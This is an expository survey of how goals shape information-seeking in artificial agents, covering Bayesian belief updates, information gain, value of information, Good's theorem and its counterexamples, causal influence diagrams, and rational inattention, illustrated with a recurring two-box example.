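# How goals direct information-seeking in artificial agents

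## Agents, beliefs and three reasons to seek information

Information-seeking is behaviour that serves, at least in part, to find something out. A robot seeks information when it stops to read a sign on a wall, and so does a chatbot when it asks its user which of two files to edit. Agents have to select what to investigate because they have limited time and energy and can learn nothing from much of what they could examine. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017), in *Motivated Cognition*, argue from work in robotics and machine learning that many of the tasks an agent could take up are impossible to learn. An agent that examined all the available information would therefore collect disconnected pieces and discover almost no useful structure. Decision theorists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have proposed ways of selecting that differ above all in how closely they tie the search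 for information to the agent's goal.

### Agents, goals and observations

An agent is anything that combines perceiving, reasoning and acting. This definition is deliberately wide. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, applies it to a thermostat, a team of robots and society itself. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, and it often includes other agents. An observation is a piece of input that the agent receives from its environment, such as a light level, a keyboard command or the page returned by a web request. Observations are the agent's only access to the world, so anything that doesn't affect them cannot affect what the agent does.

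A goal here is whatever ranks outcomes for the agent, whether or not the agent could state it. A thermostat, for example, has a built-in preference for a pleasant room temperature, though hardly anyone would say it knows this.

Engineers write goals down in two main ways. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. A preference distribution assigns a probability to each possible observation. These probabilities represent how welcome each observation is, not how likely it is, so an agent can "prefer" an observation that it has almost no chance of making. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, converts a reward into a preference distribution by making each observation's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. One extra unit of reward therefore makes an observation about 2.7 times as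 probable under that distribution.

The web agent in *ICA* (2026) shows how these terms apply to a language model. Its actions are search, fetch and answer. A search returns a ranked list of addresses, titles and snippets, and a fetch returns the content of a page as text or as a picture of the page. These results are the agent's observations. Only the answer delivers anything to the user. Search and fetch are information-seeking actions, meaning actions that an agent takes at least partly for what they reveal.

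### Beliefs and how observations change them

An agent seldom sees the whole state of the world. Instead, it has a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. A belief records uncertainty that a single best guess would leave out. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of an office building, on either the fourth floor or the seventh. A best guess of "fourth floor" would omit the fact that matters most for the robot's next move, which is that it is lost and might do well to ask for directions.

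When an observation arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arrival in s′. The divisor only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues apply the rule to a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The robot can tell only whether it is on the goal. It starts with equal belief in the other three squares and steps east. Each step goes the right way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that meets a wall stays put. If the robot does not find itself on the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another step east, still without reaching the goal, the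 figures are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The second square has lost most of its probability because a robot there would very likely have reached the goal. The robot learned where it probably was by walking and not reaching the goal, without ever stopping to look.

Language-model agents rarely hold a belief in this exact form. In *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent reads a document's abstract and then sends queries to uncover the rest, the states are sets of found and unfound passages. The agent cannot list the passages it has not seen, so it cannot give each one a probability. Its belief is a structured written record of the search so far, and the researchers separately ask the agent how complete it thinks its information is.

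### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Entropy is zero when one state has probability 1, and greatest when all states are equally probable. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and N equally likely possibilities have log₂ N bits. The corridor robot's uncertainty fell from 1.58 bits to 1.37 after its first step and 1.08 after its second.

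Information gain is the fall in entropy that the agent can expect from an observation. For a look that leaves the world as it was,

IG(a) = H(b) − Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) H(bₒ)

where bₒ is the belief that the agent would hold after observing o. The formula averages over possible observations because the agent has to choose the look before it knows the result. The averaging matters, since a single result can leave the agent less certain than before. Take an agent that is 90% sure of something and runs a test that is right 90% of the time. If the test disagrees, the agent is left at fifty-fifty. Averaged over everything the test might report, though, the gain is never negative.

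Statisticians have chosen experiments by this measure since Dennis Lindley's work in the 1950s. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the gain can concern nearly any quantity, such as the parameters of a model, the location of a function's maximum, or a future prediction. A model may also contain "nuisance" quantities that it needs but that nobody wants to learn about. How informative an observation is therefore depends on which quantity someone has chosen to learn about. The formula also contains no goal, so a bit about the weather on the day of a picnic counts the same as a bit about the weather on that date a century ago.

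### Acting over time

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, puts the pieces together into a model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state:

POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Ω, O)

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, R the reward function and Ω the set of observations. T and O are the two probabilities from the belief update. The agent's task is to choose actions that maximize expected reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

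This list does not separate information-seeking actions from other actions, and Kaelbling and colleagues regard that as a strength of the model. They observe that every action both affects the world and reveals something. For example, stopping to ask a question delays a robot's arrival, and driving on may lead to a crash that shows the robot it has entered a dead end.

In a well-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the reward's door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door at random yields −45 points on average, so it is better to listen first. Over a long run of such choices, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other (three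 times on the left and once on the right, say), and then open the door where it has heard the tiger less often. If hearing is only 65% reliable, the required margin rises to five. The agent has no built-in preference for information and listens only because of its reward function and its uncertainty about where the tiger is.

Designers of language-model agents often distinguish actions that gather information from actions that carry out the task, a distinction the POMDP doesn't make. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) divide an agent's moves into context actions, such as asking the user, retrieving a passage or calling a tool, and task actions, which commit to an output. They define a context action as one that *primarily* changes what the agent knows. The qualifier is needed because a question also uses tokens and the user's patience.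 They also separate three things that they find mixed up in everyday prompting: what the agent currently takes to be true, what each possible question could reveal, and which final outcomes matter.

### Attending, exploring and asking

Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2015), in *Active learning and decision making*, describe information-seeking as ranging from a glance at a relevant object to scientific research. It helps to divide this range by what the agent is choosing.

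Attending is choosing which of the already available signals to process, because an agent can take in only so many. Goals strongly influence this choice in people. *Real-world visual search goes beyond eye movements* describes a classic experiment in which Alfred Yarbus showed people an image, asked them different questions about it and tracked their eyes. The path of their gaze changed drastically with the question.

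Exploring means choosing which situations to enter so that new signals become available. Sometimes this requires moving away from the goal. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* describes a small maze in which the agent starts at the top, midway between two squares. One holds a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 10. Only a square at the bottom reveals which is which, so the agent should go down first. In other cases, the agent can explore without a detour. The same paper includes a grid in which the agent gets imprecise readings of its own position. Almost any move there reduces its uncertainty, so it can learn while heading straight for the goal.

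Attending and exploring are not sharply distinct. *Revisiting active perception* quotes an early suggestion by the computer-vision researchers Barrow and Popplestone that a machine unsure of what it sees could walk round the object, or prod it. Both actions are meant to help the machine see better, but prodding also intervenes in the scene.

Asking means choosing a question to put to a person or another source. The answer depends on the state of the world and on what the other party knows and is willing to tell. In *Collaborative Battleship*, the game in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), a Captain who cannot see the ships can either explore by firing at a square or ask a question of a Spotter who can see them. The researchers had 42 people play the game in pairs on 8×8 boards so that they could compare language models with human players.

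*CaRT* (2025) distinguishes explicit information-seeking, in which an outside party such as a person supplies the answer, from implicit information-seeking, in which a model makes progress by reasoning to itself. The implicit kind looks like asking, but it falls outside the account given here because it brings in no new observation. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from longer reasoning, since its belief would already reflect everything its evidence implies. Real models do gain from it, which is one sign of how far they are from the ideal. A web search is harder to classify, because sending the query resembles asking, while following a link to an unfamiliar site is closer to exploring.

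### Two boxes, two looks

A small problem is enough to compare the theories. A prize worth 10 is in one of two boxes, L or R, and the other is empty. The agent believes the prize is in L with probability 0.6 and in R with probability 0.4. It may take one free look, then it opens one box and keeps whatever is inside.

It can choose between two looks. One is a test that indicates a box and is right 90% of the time, whichever box holds the prize. The other is a display that shows one of eight equally likely patterns. The pattern is unrelated to the prize.

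This is the tiger problem with most of the risk removed. A wrong choice earns nothing, but neither wrong choices nor looks are penalised, so any preference for one look over another must come from how the agent values information. The display is included because an observation can be completely unpredictable to an agent and still be useless to it, although unpredictability and usefulness usually go together. The modeller decides whether to include the pattern in the "state" that the agent has beliefs about. This choice matters because information gain is always measured relative to what the agent has beliefs about.

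An agent may seek information for three reasons. First, what it learns may change which box it opens and so raise its expected winnings. The value of information measures that increase. Second, uncertainty may itself count against a course of action. In active inference, for example, an agent minimises expected free energy, which is lower for actions expected to yield information or preferred observations. Third, novelty may bring an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions or learning and would receive even if both boxes were empty.

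Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2018) make a related distinction in animal behaviour. Animals sometimes sample information to settle a question relevant to a familiar task, and sometimes search in an open-ended way that may reveal new tasks. An experiment with monkeys that Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer describe in *Motivated Cognition* helps to separate the motives for seeking information. On each trial, a monkey had an even chance of a large or a small reward, and it first had to choose one of two visual cues. One cue then changed into a pattern that reliably predicted the size of the reward. The other changed into one of two patterns that were only randomly related to the reward. The choice of cue did not affect the reward, and the monkey had no later decision that the information could improve. The monkeys still came to prefer the informative cue, and in a follow-up study they gave up some juice to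 see it. A desire to make better decisions cannot explain this preference, and novelty does not explain it well either, since both cues ended in one of two patterns. The most likely remaining explanation is that the monkeys valued knowing what reward was coming.

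## Value of information: what an answer is worth to a goal

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do at its goal if it learns something before it acts. It is measured in the units of that goal, such as money, points or patients cured. The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the concept in 1966, and *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) still uses his definition. The value of observing a variable is the most utility an agent can obtain when it observes the variable minus the most it can obtain when it does not.

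### Perfect and imperfect information

Suppose an agent has to choose an act a, and u(a, s) is how well that act turns out in state s. An agent that chooses at once takes the act with the highest expected utility under its belief b. An agent that learns the state first can take the best act for that state, whichever it is. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s)

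Both terms average over states and pick the best act, but in opposite orders. Perfect information lets the agent choose a different act for each state instead of one act for all of them.

Most looks are imperfect. If a look e produces an observation o, the agent revises its belief to bₒ and then takes the best act under the revised belief. The expected value of the look is

EVSI(e) = Σₒ Pr(o | e, b) maxₐ Σₛ bₒ(s) u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) u(a, s)

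Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed both formulas for business problems such as whether to accept a batch of parts after testing a few of them, which is why the second quantity is called the expected value of *sample* information (EVSI). They also defined the value of each individual result as the expected utility of the act the agent now prefers minus that of the act it would have taken without the result, both calculated using the revised belief. A result that doesn't change the agent's choice is worth zero, and EVSI is the average of these values over all possible results.

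In the two-box problem, the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the prize of 10 being in L. Opening L earns 6 on average and opening R earns 4, so without more information the agent opens L. With perfect information about the prize's location, it would always earn 10, so that information is worth 4.

The test that is right 90% of the time indicates L with probability 0.58. The agent's belief in L then rises to 0.93 and it opens L, as it would have done without the test, so this result is worth nothing. The test indicates R with probability 0.42. The agent's belief in R then rises from 0.40 to 0.86, and it opens R instead. Under the new belief, R earns 8.57 on average and L only 1.43, so this result is worth 7.14. Multiplying by 0.42 gives 3, the value of the test, which comes entirely from the chance that the result changes the agent's choice. The agent therefore expects to earn 9 with the test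 instead of 6.

The display is worth 0 because the agent still assigns L a probability of 0.6 and still opens L whichever of the eight patterns appears. Seeing the pattern resolves three bits of uncertainty, but only about which pattern would appear.

A weak test of the prize can also be worthless. Suppose a test is right only 60% of the time. If it indicates L, belief in L rises to 0.69. If it indicates R, belief in L falls to exactly 0.5, where the two boxes are equally good and switching gains nothing. No result makes R strictly the better choice, so the test is worth 0, even though it carries about 0.03 bits of information about where the prize is. Other accuracies give these figures:

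| How often the test is right | Information about the prize (bits) | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 3 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 4 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 100% nearly doubles the information but adds only a third to the value. The 60% threshold depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that thought both boxes equally likely would earn 5 without a test and 6 with the 60% test, so the test would be worth 1 to it. A weak test is worth nothing to an agent that already favors one box so strongly that the result can't change its choice.

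An answer's value can also diverge from how much uncertainty it removes, because an agent can act on some facts more effectively than on others. For example, suppose a company bidding for a contract knows neither its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, nor the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The company wins if it bids below the rival, and its profit is then its bid minus its cost. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning its own cost exactly would add 1/96 to that, while learning the rival's bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival's bid is worth 27 times as much to know, even though its range is only twice as wide, or one extra bit of uncertainty. A company that knows the rival's bid can go just below it when it expects a profit and stay out otherwise, whereas one that knows only its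 own cost can adjust its bid a little but still has to guess what will win.

### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal agent

None of the values so far is negative, because the worst an agent can do with information is ignore it, as the textbook section on decision problems *The Value of Information and Control* points out. A slightly longer argument also explains when the value is exactly zero.

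Let p be the probability that the prize is in L. Opening L earns 10p on average and opening R earns 10(1 − p). On a graph with p along the bottom, these are two straight lines that cross in the middle. The best the agent can achieve is the higher of the two:

V(p) = 10 · max(p, 1 − p)

This traces a V with a minimum of 5 at p = 0.5. The V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The highest expected utility is convex for any number of acts and states, because each act's expected utility is linear in the belief and the maximum of linear functions is convex.

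Before an agent looks, the beliefs it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, average out to the belief it has now. With the 90% test, the agent's belief in L will become 0.931 with probability 0.58 or 0.143 with probability 0.42, which averages to 0.6. Its expected winnings with the test therefore lie at p = 0.6 on the straight line joining the V's points at those two beliefs. Because the V is convex, this line is never below it between those points. At p = 0.6, the line is at 9 and the V is at 6.

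With the 60% test, the new belief is either 0.69 or 0.50. Both lie on the right arm of the V, which is straight, so the average value is exactly 6. In general, a test is worth nothing if one act is still among the best under every belief the test could produce.

This result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, though he was not the first to discover it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, dates Ramsey's note to the 1920s and reprints its diagram, a convex curve with the gain from an experiment marked as a vertical gap. Good's proof is algebraic. It writes the value of choosing now as the maximum of a sum and the value of choosing after the experiment as a sum of maxima, which is never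 smaller.

Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. The experiment must not change what the agent is asking about. He recalls a film scene in which a man responsible for keeping a match dry lights it to check that it is dry. The agent must also be certain that it will learn properly and act well afterwards. If a prisoner expects his captor to implant a parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment finds, he has good reason to refuse it. So does a compulsive loser, who would draw the right conclusion and then deliberately choose the worst act.

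The proof places much weaker conditions on the form in which evidence arrives. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that makes something more probable without making it certain, as a glimpse in poor light might. Skyrms extends it further, to an agent that cannot describe in advance what it might observe. Roughly, the agent needs only to trust how its beliefs will change, so that its present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. But the guarantee depends on the agent having definite probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 40% and 70%, under the plausible decision theories proposed for them.

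### Several looks in a row

EVSI prices one look followed by one act. An agent that acts repeatedly has to weigh looks against each other and against acting now, and a POMDP handles all of this in one equation. The value of holding belief b is

V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(bₒ) ]

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum averages V over the beliefs that an action might lead to, just as EVSI does. An action's score therefore already includes the value of what the action reveals, and adding a bonus for information would make an agent that could solve the equation exactly count that value twice.

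In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that listened once and then had to open a door would have an expected reward of −6.5, compared with −45 for opening one at random. A single listen is therefore worth 38.5 points, far more than the 1-point penalty for listening. An agent that can listen again does even better.

*The Value of Information and Control* describes a larger case in which an agent must decide whether to raise the alarm about a possible fire. Checking for smoke lowers the agent's utility by 20 and has no direct benefit, but the optimal policy includes a check once a report has come in, because the later decision to call can depend on what the agent finds. The same model can be used to value a sensor before anyone installs it. If the agent doesn't know whether someone has tampered with the alarm, its best policy is worth −22.6. Learning about tampering in time for the decision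 to call raises this to −21.3, a gain of 1.3. Learning earlier, in time to decide whether to check for smoke, raises it to −20.9, a gain of 1.7, which is the most any tampering sensor can be worth.

The smoke example also shows how influence can destroy information. If the agent could make or prevent smoke without seeing whether there was a fire, smoke would no longer be a sign of fire, and the agent's best policy would be worth −23.2, worse than before.

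Solving a POMDP exactly is seldom practical, so a common shortcut is to estimate the myopic value of each possible observation, which assumes the agent must act immediately after it. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) defines the value of observing one variable as the difference in expected value between two decision models that differ only in the order of observations and decisions, and shows how to calculate it exactly from a single model. Even an exact myopic value can mislead an agent that could make several observations before acting.

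Suppose the agent with the two boxes can take the 60% test twice, with independent errors. Either test alone is worth 0. But if both indicate R, the agent's belief in R rises to 0.6 and it should switch to R, which gains 2 on average. This happens with probability 0.24, so the pair is worth 0.48. If each test costs 0.1, a myopic agent sees no return on the first test and opens L. An agent that plans ahead takes the first test, and takes the second only if the first indicates R. After costs, it gains about 0.33 more on average than the myopic agent.

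Two questions can even be worthless separately but decisive together. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result on one slip of paper. On another slip they write "same" if the coin came up heads and the prize is in L, or tails and the prize is in R, and "different" otherwise. Neither slip alone helps a reader find the prize, because the first records only the coin toss and "same" is equally likely wherever the prize is. A reader of both slips knows exactly where the prize is, so each slip is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 4. Van Merwijk and colleagues use this construction, which logicians call exclusive or, in their proofs about which observations can be valuable. The bidding company is a milder case. Knowing both its cost and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96.

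Observations can also overlap. Two copies of a perfect test are worth 4 each alone, but still only 4 together. An agent that ranks its questions one at a time may therefore ask for the same answer twice, and it may also miss pairs of questions that it should have asked together.

### Which variables a goal makes worth knowing

All these values depend on probabilities and payoffs, and the designer of a system often knows neither. But the designer usually knows which variables affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how much can be inferred from that knowledge alone. The paper represents the problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are the agent's decision, its utility and the other variables. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent observes that variable before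 deciding.

In a diagram of the two boxes, arrows run from the prize to the test result, from the test result to the choice of box, and from both the prize and the choice to the winnings. The pattern on the display has only one arrow, which runs to the choice.

The criterion for a useless observation is a condition on this graph. Let D be the decision, Pa(D) everything the agent observes before making it, and U_D the utilities that the decision can affect. An observation X is *nonrequisite* if

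X ⟂ U_D | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

In words, once the decision and all the other observations are known, X carries no further information about the utility. One can check this by tracing every path between X and the utility, ignoring the direction of the arrows, to see whether each is blocked. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it from one of its causes to one of its effects, or between two of its effects. A common effect of two variables blocks the path between them unless it, or something it influences, is known. For example, if a lawn is known to be wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely, even though the sprinkler and the rain are otherwise unconnected.

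The pattern's only path to the winnings runs through the choice of box, which is known, so the pattern is nonrequisite. The test result also has an unblocked path back to the prize and on to the winnings, so it is requisite. To find out whether an unobserved variable would be worth knowing, one adds an arrow from it to the decision and applies the same check. This works only for variables that the decision does not affect, since otherwise the arrows would form a loop.

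Everitt and colleagues prove that for a single decision the criterion is both sound and complete. Soundness means that any variable it rules out is worth nothing in every model with that graph. Completeness means that any variable it does not rule out is worth something in at least one model with that graph. No criterion that uses the graph alone can therefore do better. A variable that passes can still be worth nothing in a particular model. The 60% test and the 90% test have the same graph and both pass, yet the 60% test is worth 0.

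This gap between dependence and value also made completeness hard to prove. An unblocked path shows that utility may depend statistically on X, but the best utility the agent can attain might be the same whether or not it observes X. For every graph that passes the criterion, Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct a model in which observing X changes the best utility the agent can attain.

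The main example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's goal is accuracy, and its inputs are each applicant's gender and high school. In this invented population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender has no effect on grades. Under the criterion, school is requisite and gender is not, so a predictor can ignore gender without losing accuracy.

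The predictor does not have race as an input, and adding it would not improve the predictions, because race is related to grades only through the school, which is already an input. Race therefore has no value of information. The prediction still depends on race, because if an applicant's race had been different, they might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction.

Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. A variable has one if every optimal policy would decide differently in some circumstances if that variable were different. We can check for one in the graph by deleting the arrows into the decision from all nonrequisite observations and seeing whether a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. The chain from race through school to prediction remains, but the arrow from gender is deleted, so gender has no response incentive.

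A decision is *counterfactually unfair* if changing a sensitive attribute such as race would change the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is unfair in this sense. In the example, the goal of accuracy gives the predictor an incentive to be unfair about race but not about gender, though a predictor could still be unfair about gender.

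Hiding the applicant's school from the predictor removes the response incentive, but it also makes race worth knowing, because the predictor can no longer get the same information from the school. If some other input correlates with race, an accurate predictor will use it. The two measures thus give opposite results for each design, and a designer who checked only one of them would miss either the existing unfairness or the unfairness that a new input could bring back.

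Response incentives are sometimes desirable. For example, an AI system ought to respond to its own shutdown button. Everitt and colleagues also define an instrumental control incentive, which concerns variables that an agent benefits from influencing rather than from knowing.

When an agent makes a series of decisions, the check has to be repeated, because removing one useless observation can make another useless. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that the repeated version is complete for a broad class of problems, including all those in which the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. Their proof doesn't cover observations of the agent's own past decisions. An agent that follows a fixed best first move already knows what it did, so it gains nothing by observing that move, even where the graph allows for a gain.

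A diagram cannot show how much a variable is worth, and its conclusions depend on its arrows being correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that such diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. They think the need to know the arrows is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of them follow from the agent's design and objective.

### Costs, computation and other people

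Raiffa and Schlaifer subtract the expected cost of gathering information from its expected value and call the result the expected net gain of sampling. This requires measuring cost and value in the same unit. In their example, a clinic director testing a new drug can count both in cures. The value is the number of future patients whom a better choice of drug would cure, and the cost is the number of present patients whom the trial fails to cure. When there is no natural shared unit, they suggest asking how much the decision maker would pay to avoid the cost, even if that cost is administrative annoyance.

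When tests have costs, the most informative one may not be the best choice. If the 90% test costs 1 and a perfect test costs 2.5, their net gains are 2 and 1.5. Before comparing tests, an agent can also calculate the value of perfect information, which is the most that anything it learns about the prize could be worth. Here that limit is 4. Raiffa and Schlaifer lower the limit as they compare tests. With the 90% test, the agent expects to earn 9 out of a possible 10, so it should pay at most 1 more for any better test than it would for this one.

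Calculating the value of an observation can itself take a lot of computation. The agent must consider every possible result, revise its belief for each, and find the best act under each revised belief. *A Closed-Form EVSI Expression for a Multinomial Data-Generating Process* (2023) quotes Dennis Lindley, a leading statistician of this school, as saying that the question of how large a sample to take "is embarrassingly difficult to answer". There are no safe rules of thumb either. The same paper cites a proof that the value of information does not reliably rise or fall with the decision maker's wealth, aversion to risk or freedom of action.

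Giving the agent more options can raise or lower the value of a test. If the agent may open only L, the 90% test is worth 0, because there is nothing to decide. If it may open either box, the test is worth 3. If it may also choose a guaranteed payment of 8, the test is worth only 1, because the agent can get 8 without testing.

Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where the decision maker thinks it will be worthwhile, and leave the rest to judgement. Calculating whether an analysis is worthwhile would itself require further analysis.

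The guarantee that free information cannot hurt fails more seriously when other people react to what the agent knows. Suppose the owner of the boxes notices whenever somebody takes the 90% test, and then halves the prize. An agent that takes the test now expects 4.5, while one that acts blind still expects 6. The test is as accurate as before, and it would still be worth 3 if the agent could take it in secret. When the owner can see the agent take it, the agent has to subtract the loss caused by the owner's reaction from the test's value.

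Others can also react in advance, by predicting what someone will choose. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes a person would take with no evidence to favour either, and puts a dollar in that one. A bystander who saw this offers the person a note naming the box with the dollar, which the person considers 90% reliable. Someone who declines the note is certain to get the dollar, while someone who reads it will follow it and get the dollar only nine times in ten. After reading the note, the person has no reason to ignore it, because the box it names now looks like the better bet. The usual formula goes wrong here because it treats the contents of the boxes as independent of how the person chooses when uninformed.

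Another of its cases, which Skyrms also discusses, uses Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains a thousand dollars. A predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expects the player to take the opaque box alone. The player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this into account. Whatever the player sees, taking both boxes will then look better, so agreeing to look is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty. An agent that follows evidential decision theory, which judges each act by what the act is evidence for, will therefore refuse a free look. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory, but he defends the theorem for causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they bring about. The psychologist's boxes are a problem for that defence, because in that case causal decision theory recommends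 refusing the note.

Even without a predictor, an answer can leave an agent worse off if knowing it makes one of the options worse. For example, if a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography looks up who the villain is, the novel is spoiled and the biography becomes the better choice, but the reader would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel more.

The value of information remains useful in ordinary settings despite these cases. A thermometer does not react to being read, and few documents are written by someone who has predicted the reader. Where somebody does react, a modeller can often include the reaction as a consequence of looking. Looking may then have negative value, like any other harmful act.

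### Questions the agent cannot price

A more basic limit is that the formulas apply only after someone has listed the possibilities. Raiffa and Schlaifer begin every analysis by having the decision maker list the acts worth comparing, the possible states of the world, the experiments worth considering and their possible results. They call the choice of which acts to consider purely intuitive, and say that searching for the best of all possible courses of action is hopeless.

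Suppose the two boxes stand on a table with a drawer, and the prize is sometimes in the drawer. Somebody who knows this might give L a probability of 0.48, R 0.32 and the drawer 0.20. For that person, asking whether the prize is in the drawer is worth 2, because one time in five the answer is yes and leads to a prize of 10 that they would otherwise have missed. The agent in the example has only two states, L and R. If it considers the question at all, it is certain that the answer will be no, so it values the question at 0, the same value it gives the display. This value is correct for the display and wrong for the question, but nothing in the agent's calculation distinguishes the two cases.

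Further evidence about the boxes will not correct the mistake. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's old probability by a factor that reflects how well the state predicts the new evidence, so a state that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Skyrms's more general version of the theorem allows the agent to be surprised by the *kind* of evidence it receives, but that evidence still only shifts belief among states already on the list.

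A designer can add a catch-all state, such as "the prize is somewhere else", and give it a probability of 0.1. But if the agent can only open L or R, learning that the prize is somewhere else leaves it with nothing better to do, so asking whether the prize is in either box is still worth 0. The designer also has to add an act, such as searching the room, and estimate how often it succeeds. If searches succeed half the time, the question is worth 0.5. If they always succeed, it is worth 1. Both the probability of "somewhere else" and the success rate of a search are guesses about things nobody has yet identified, and the question's value depends on them.

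## Attention and learning when capacity is limited

An agent that has listed every possibility may still be unable to process everything it could observe about them. In the two-box problem, each look had a fixed accuracy, so the agent could only choose whether to take it. An agent with limited capacity often has the evidence already and must decide how much of it to process and which mistakes to accept.

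### Rational inattention

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how agents with limited capacity choose what to attend to. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that actions can depend on observations only through a channel that passes a limited number of bits. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) review later work in *Rational Inattention* and say the theory differs from other models of costly information because the agent can choose a signal of any form. For example, a manager setting a price might follow costs closely and demand loosely, or watch for slumps and ignore small changes in either.

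The choice comes down to f(y|x), the probability of taking action y when the state is x. The agent picks f to maximize

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x)

Here U is utility and λ is the penalty per unit of information. I(y; x) is the mutual information between action and state, which is how much an observer would expect to learn about the state from seeing only the agent's action. Sims set a hard limit on this quantity, while many later models penalize it instead.

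The signal does not appear in the formula, because in an optimal strategy each signal leads to a different action. An agent that distinguished two signals but responded to both in the same way would waste capacity. All eight patterns on the display lead the agent to open the same box, so it should use no bits to tell them apart.

### The fewest bits that will do

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, shows how many bits a given level of performance requires. Distortion is the loss from acting on a compressed version of the facts, and the rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits that keep the average distortion at or below D. In the two-box problem, let D be the probability of opening the wrong box. Then

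R(D) = H(0.4) − H(D), for D between 0 and 0.4

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The first term is the agent's uncertainty at the start, and the second is the uncertainty it can afford to keep.

| How often the agent opens the right box | Fewest bits needed | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 8 |
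| 90% | 0.50 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.89 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0.97 | 10 |

The agent can be right 60% of the time without any bits of information by always opening L. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 100% takes 0.08 bits, almost as many as raising it from 60% to 70%.

The 90% test carries 0.51 bits, slightly more than the minimum needed for its overall success rate, because it is equally accurate for both boxes. A signal that uses the minimum is right 94% of the time when the prize is in L and 84% when it is in R, the less likely box. The form of the signal matters more when fewer bits are available. The 60% test carries 0.03 bits and is worth nothing. A signal designed for this problem could use the same 0.03 bits to indicate R only about one time in seven and be right 64% of those times. The agent would then switch to R whenever the signal indicated it, which makes the signal worth 0.4.

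When information has a price, the agent's best strategy takes a simple form, which Maćkowiak and colleagues derive for any utility function:

f(y|x) ∝ p(y) exp(U(y, x)/λ)

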